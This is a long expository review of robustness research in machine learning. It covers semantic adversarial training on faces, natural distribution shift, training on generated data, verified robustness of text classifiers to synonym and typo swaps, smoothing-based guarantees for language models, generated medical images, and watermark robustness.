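Earlier research had suggested that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy. Gowal and colleagues present their results on faces as evidence that this need not happen when the changes are semantic. Pixel-level training mostly did lower clean accuracy, on all four attributes at 8/255 and on three at 4/255. At 4/255 it raised accuracy on smiling by 0.9 points, an exception they don't mention in the text when they call the trade-off consistent.

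In principle, accuracy and robustness don't conflict if the changes leave the label alone. A classifier that answers correctly using only the label part of the latents is accurate, and swapping the rest doesn't affect it. They can conflict when the unwanted cue also works in the test set. If people smile for the flash in the test photographs too, a smile detector that ignores brightness loses some useful evidence and has to make up the loss elsewhere, as AdvMix apparently did.

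The results support the claim that accuracy is "not necessarily at odds" with robustness, but not the stronger claim that robustness of this kind produces accuracy. CutMix improved clean accuracy on every attribute but was less accurate under perturbation than nominal training. With the unbiased generator of red, green and blue digits, adversarial search led to lower accuracy than random mixing.

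### From generated changes to real ones

Two large studies from the following years give some reason for caution. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used unmodified photographs from new sources, and others used artificial changes such as blur, noise and pixel-level attacks. The study also corrected for a confusion that affects much robustness research, which is that a model may do better on shifted photographs merely because it does better on all photographs. For a model f, they define effective robustness as

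$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach on the shifted set. A method that raises both accuracies by two points may therefore add no effective robustness.

ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of photographs collected to match the original test set. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on it had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to pixel-level attacks. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped on several natural shifts, but it helped only a little. Pixel-level training made models more consistent across neighbouring video frames than their accuracy predicted. However, on one of the two video collections it left them 8.5 points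 less accurate, on average, than comparable models without it. Taori and colleagues did not test edits made by a generator like AdvMix's, so their correlations are a reason for caution about artificial tests in general but don't settle the question for AdvMix.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models on six data sets. Several of AdvMix's developers worked on the study, though Kohli did not. In one setting, a feature such as colour predicted the label in training but not in testing, as with the coloured digits. CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to give a picture a new value of the unwanted feature, was the most consistent method in that setting. When some values of the feature were merely rare in training, pretraining on ImageNet worked best. No method was best in every case.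 CycleGAN's success supports the idea behind AdvMix, but Wiles and colleagues specified which feature CycleGAN should change.

High accuracy on generated images also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on real ones. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that if generated and real images never coincide, however similar they look, a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers includes one that is almost as accurate as possible on the generated images and almost as wrong as possible on the real ones. They found such a classifier in practice using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error was 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones.

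Nobody would train such a classifier by accident, and Odunlami and colleagues found that among ordinarily trained networks, errors on generated and real images rose and fell together. They also recover a guarantee if neither the classifier's output nor the true label's probability can change abruptly between similar images. The bound then depends on how many real images lie too far from any generated one. Pixel-level training discourages abrupt changes in the classifier's output, so a classifier trained in both ways might transfer what it learns from generated faces to real ones more reliably, though Gowal and colleagues did not try the combination.

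Image generators have improved greatly since 2020. Researchers now edit pictures with diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step and can follow written instructions. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used one in *CNS-Bench* to apply 14 styles and kinds of weather at five strengths, then tested more than 40 classifiers. Some rankings changed with the strength. ViT, a vision transformer, lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with when a painting style was applied lightly, but more when it was applied heavily. Testing at only one strength can therefore give the wrong answer about which model is most robust.

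Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated rain, snow and fog with real photographs of bad weather. One classifier's accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% until the weather became fairly heavy, then fell, but remained higher than on the real photographs. The researchers attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. That may be right, but photographs taken in a real storm can have those differences as well as the snow. Formula-based effects have a similar problem. In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports that performance on artificial snow closely predicts performance in real snow, while artificial fog and brightness changes are poor predictors of performance under the real conditions.

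Current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also lose accuracy under realistic edits. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, had image editors add glare, shadow, clutter or busy textures to scenes a robot might face. Annotators checked each edit and corrected the question or answer where needed. Accuracy on the same scenes fell from 64.3% before editing to 40.1% after for the Qwen3.6 models, and from 51.0% to 35.5% for the older Qwen3-VL models. Two other model families scored only about 10% to 12% before the edits, so their accuracy could not fall much. Some edits partly hide the object in question, so testing people on the edited pictures would show how much of the loss a careful viewer could avoid.

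The most direct evidence on transfer comes from a Google DeepMind team that built its generated scenes in the real world. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. They photographed each scene and had an image editor change one thing: a coloured cloth as background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or a new object to handle. A video model then predicted eight seconds of what the robot's cameras would see as it acted, and people judged whether the robot succeeded. Finally, the team recreated the edited scenes with real props and ran the robot in them.

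The generated scenes correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. Predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with those in real trials, though four kinds of change are too few for this to be strong evidence. A developer could use such a simulator to find out which changes hurt most, but not to estimate success rates, because its predictions were too low throughout. The simulator also revealed specific dangers. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the robot made the same mistakes.

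Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) offer a modern counterpart to AdvMix for training in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. Their main test, Waterbirds, mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. They cut out each bird automatically, used a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds around it, and trained the network to represent the bird similarly whatever the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs. On a second dataset, MetaShift, it rose from 61.3% to 81.7%. Both tests used unedited images.

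Much of the gain on Waterbirds did not require a generator. GroupDRO, which gives more weight in training to whichever combination the network handles worst, reached 91.6% by itself. When Yadav and colleagues added the generated pictures but left out the step that matches different views of the same bird, accuracy was 89.6%, so the pictures did not help as extra data alone. On MetaShift, GroupDRO alone reached only 67.1%, and the full method made a real difference. The method also avoids AdvMix's hardest problem, deciding what must stay the same, because the bird's outline marks it. This works when the misleading cue is the background, but an outline can't separate a face from the light that falls on it.

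## Meaningful changes in text and medical images

Changes to text are easier to specify than changes of lighting, because text consists of separate symbols and a person can list the allowed replacements for each. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed a few synonym swaps or typing errors per sentence. For most of their test sentences, they could prove that no allowed combination would make the classifier wrong.

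Kohli was one of the authors. He also co-authored a later project that generated extra training images for medical classifiers. The project covers much richer changes than word swaps, but it provides test results instead of proofs.

### Counting the variants of a sentence

Huang and colleagues used film reviews labelled positive or negative and news articles sorted by topic. Their specification requires the classifier to keep giving the correct label after up to δ substitutions. For synonyms, they took word pairs from a paraphrase database and kept the pairs in which both words were the same part of speech. For typos, they allowed each character to be replaced by one neighbouring key on an American keyboard.

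One of the reviews reads "you've seen them a million times". It has 26 letters, so there are 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. A computer can run the classifier on all of them to get an exact answer. But the number of variants grows quickly with length, and one sentence in the film-review test set has more than 1.4 million.

HotFlip, a standard attack on text classifiers, is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate which substitutions will do the most damage and tries only those. Like the search in AdvMix, it can miss a harmful variant.

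### A region that contains every variant

Huang and colleagues wanted a proof without the enumeration. A text classifier represents each word or character as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Joined end to end, the embeddings make the whole sentence a single point x₀ in a space with many dimensions. Each of the M possible single substitutions gives another point, p₁ to p_M. To allow for δ substitutions, the method moves each of these points δ times as far from the original:

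$$z_m = x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0)$$

The paper then takes the smallest convex region that contains x₀ and all the points z_m. It calls this region a simplex, which is a triangle extended to more dimensions.

Suppose δ is 2, and someone replaces "film" with "movie" and "great" with "superb". The swaps change different parts of the long list of numbers, so their effects add up, and the new sentence is at x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + (p₂ − x₀). This point is halfway between z₁ and z₂, so it lies inside the region. The same holds for any other pair of swaps, so M + 1 corners cover all the pairs, and nobody has to list them.

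The region also contains points that correspond to no sentence. These points make a proof harder, but a proof for the whole region still covers every real variant. A box with a separate range for each number, as in the image work, would be much too large because it would include sentences with every word replaced at once.

### From the region to a proof

The network's first layer computes weighted sums and passes each through a function that never decreases. Each unit's output therefore reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the region, so the method runs the layer on each corner and records the range of every unit.

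From the second layer on, it uses interval bound propagation, as the group had done for images, and works only with those ranges. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 3. The calculated range runs from 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 to 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. If a and b always rise together, the true range is narrower, but the calculation doesn't take this into account. The excess width builds up from layer to layer.

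As with images, the proof succeeds if the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, whatever the value of δ.

For networks trained in the usual way, the ranges are nearly always too wide to prove anything. Huang and colleagues therefore trained theirs to have narrow ones, with a loss that mixes two terms:

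$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z_K, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z_K(\delta), y)$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label and z_K holds the network's ordinary scores. The worst-case scores ẑ_K combine the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. During training, κ falls steadily from 1, which corresponds to nominal training, to 0.25.

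For example, suppose a positive review ordinarily scores 2.0 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative", which gives an ordinary loss of 0.08. Suppose also that the allowed typos could lower the first score to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.2. The typos still provably can't change the label, but the worst-case loss is 0.55. With κ = 0.25, the total loss is 0.44. Almost all of it comes from the worst-case term, so training keeps widening the safety margin.

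### What verifiable training gained and cost

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under the HotFlip attack, and verified accuracy, all in per cent. The verified figures come from trying every variant, so they are exact.

| Test | Nominal training | Random variants | Adversarial training | Verifiable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, up to 3 typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
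| Reviews, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| News, up to 2 typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

On reviews with typos, adversarial training reaches 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but its verified accuracy is only 25.8%. HotFlip therefore missed a harmful variant for about half of the test sentences. In one case, changing "seen" to "sern" changed the prediction for a review from negative to positive. Nobody can measure the same error for AdvMix, because that would require trying every possible style of a face.

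Verifiable training raised the figure from 25.8% to 73.1% but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The case for it is weaker with synonyms, where its verified accuracy was only 1.9 points higher than adversarial training's and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. No review in the test set had more than 5,136 synonym variants, so a developer could reasonably train adversarially and then check every variant by brute force.

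Part of the difficulty is that synonyms don't always have similar embeddings, which makes the region large. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, they could use interval bounds to verify up to 33.2% more examples, though clean accuracy fell slightly.

### When a synonym changes the meaning

One of the harmful swaps that Huang and colleagues found turns "fails loudly" into "fails aloud", which is not quite natural English. A proof that a classifier is robust to synonym swaps is only as good as the list of synonyms. If the list contains a swap that changes the meaning, the specification requires the classifier to give the wrong answer, just as a pixel limit that is too large requires it to label a grey rectangle as a bus.

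This still causes trouble with language models. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) automatically edited students' answers and tested how reliably a model marked them. Synonym swaps harmed its reliability more than typos did, while paraphrases made almost no difference. In the failures the researchers examined, the swap had altered the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, so it was reasonable for the model to mark the answer wrong.

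Huang and colleagues also tested only small, shallow networks, both convolutional and fully connected, and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. They excluded contextual embeddings, in which the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. In such embeddings, replacing one word also changes the numbers for its neighbours, so the combined effect of two swaps is no longer the sum of their separate effects, and the argument about the midpoint fails.

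### Verifying language models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later research keeps the same specification and kind of task. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) aim to prove that no combination of synonym swaps changes a text classifier's label. They define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space. This is convenient, but it brings back a norm bound, and words can be close in that space without meaning the same thing.

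Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, tested small transformers that take a description of a person and predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained the embeddings to place words such as "male" and "female" very close together, then tried to prove that no change within that small distance could alter the prediction. The proof succeeded for 90% of 50 sentences with a network of eight transformer blocks, but for only 12% with ten blocks, although both networks had 88% accuracy. The researchers don't know whether the larger network was less fair or just harder to verify.

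For large models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many random versions of the input, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied it to GPT-3.5. Their method hides some of the words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms. If someone alters d words of an n-word sentence, and each random version keeps s of the original words, then the share of votes for any label can change by at most

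$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

If two words of a ten-word sentence are kept for each vote, altering one word can change at most 20% of the votes. A label with 75% of a two-way vote would still win. Altering two words can change up to 38%, which might overturn the result, so the guarantee for this sentence covers one word.

Using 1,000 random versions of each text, Wang and colleagues could guarantee the answer against changes to an average of 1.58 words in film reviews and 3.51 in news articles. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence and applies to the vote, not to a single reply from the model.

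I also doubt one step of the proof. It assumes that two sentences produce the same random version whenever the words that differ are hidden. But the method fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, and different words can have different synonyms.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guarantees against synonym swaps would be hard to extend to arbitrary word swaps, because arbitrary swaps usually destroy a sentence's meaning. Proofs for language models therefore remain limited to small networks or a few changed words, and still depend on someone's definition of a synonym.

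### Generating medical images

Hospitals stain tissue differently, use different scanners and treat different patients, and nobody has a list of how these differences change an image. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (*Nature Medicine*), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to learn those changes from data. According to the preprint (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023), Kohli started the project with Olivia Wiles and Sven Gowal, advised on it and helped revise the manuscript.

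The method has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on medical images, including unlabelled ones, so that it can generate an image for a requested diagnosis. It can also take a second request, such as the patient's sex or the hospital.
2. Generate images in equal numbers for each sex or hospital, while keeping each disease as common as it was in the original data.
3. Train the diagnostic classifier on a mixture of real and generated images.

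This method creates a new image to fit a label, whereas AdvMix alters an existing photograph and has to preserve its label. Nobody therefore has to separate the latents that affect the label from those that don't, but the generator must have learned what the disease looks like in each group of patients. The method samples images at random, as RandMix does, and doesn't search for those the classifier is most likely to misclassify.

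Ktena and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of images, each time including data from a source the classifier had not trained on.

**Tissue samples.** The classifier was trained to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using images from three hospitals, and was tested on images from a fourth with a different staining procedure. The preprint reports a gain of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy over the baseline. The journal version reports relative improvements of 48.5% over a model with no augmentation and 3.2% over one trained with random colour changes. The 7.7-point and 48.5% figures must use different baselines or measures, because they could describe the same gain in accuracy only if the baseline was far worse than guessing. The 3.2% figure is more useful, since random colour changes are an easy and obvious remedy for differences in staining. Using both methods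 together gave the best results.

The chest X-ray classifier was trained on one large American collection and tested on another for five conditions. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Average AUC rose by a relative 5.2%, enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84. The gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.

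**Skin conditions.** The classifier was trained on cases from Hawaii and California, and the harder of its two outside tests used images from Australia. Ktena and colleagues also removed training images to make one sex rare, leaving at most 100 images of that sex in the more skewed setting. In that setting, high-risk sensitivity, the share of dangerous conditions that the classifier caught, was 63.5% better than the baseline on the Australian images. The gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller.

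The skin result is the most striking and needs the most careful reading. If the 63.5% is a relative gain, as it appears to be, it would raise a sensitivity of 40% to about 65%, and the classifier would still miss about a third of the dangerous cases. The sex that was rare in training was also more common in the Australian data, so the test strongly favored any method that made up for the shortage. The high-risk group has four conditions in the preprint, including hives, and three in the journal version, yet the percentages are the same in both.

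The skin generator's training data also included unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian test populations. A clinic with many photographs of its own but no specialist to label them could realistically have the same advantage. But the skin results don't show how well the classifier would work in a population that nobody had planned for. The X-ray generator was trained without images from the second collection, and the tissue generator without images from the test hospital, so their smaller gains are better evidence about unexpected changes.

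### Checking the generated images

The evidence that AdvMix preserved labels was a set of plausible faces. Ktena and colleagues instead had three dermatologists each rate 488 generated skin images. On average, the dermatologists found half of the images good enough to diagnose. For those images, their first diagnosis matched the requested condition 56.0% of the time, and one of their top three did so 67.7% of the time. The rates were almost the same for 789 real photographs of the same conditions, where dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' combined diagnosis 54.0% and 67.1% of the time.

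So a generated image that a specialist could diagnose was about as recognisable as a real one. The half that specialists could not diagnose is a concern, although real photographs can also be too poor to diagnose. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may produce wrong images for a rare combination of disease and patient group, and that a classifier trained on them would make confident mistakes about those patients. They recommend using generated images only alongside further data collection and tests on real images.

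In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that generated X-rays made classifiers more accurate and reduced the differences between demographic groups.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a study of several kinds of medical image, found that stopping classifiers from using demographic shortcuts made them fairer on familiar data, but that the gain did not carry over to new data. Ktena and colleagues report a 31.7% smaller gap between races on X-rays, but they could measure this only on the collection they trained on, because the second collection has no race labels. The improvement therefore might not hold at another hospital. The narrower gap between the sexes did hold in the second collection, which makes it the stronger result.

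### Watermarks and everyday edits

Kohli and Gowal also led the original SynthID project, according to Google DeepMind (2023). SynthID hides a watermark in AI-generated images so that software can recognise them, and the watermark has to survive ordinary editing. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) define robustness to such editing as average performance over changes that preserve the image's content. They treat deliberate attacks as a separate, worst-case problem.

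They chose 30 common edits, such as compression, brightness changes and added text, and used human judgements to set a reasonable maximum strength for each. On 10,000 photographs, with false alarms held to 0.1%, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of watermarks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when each edit was at its most severe setting. That setting is fixed in advance and isn't always the one most likely to cause a failure, so the second figure is not a worst case of the kind Huang and colleagues could prove for short sentences.
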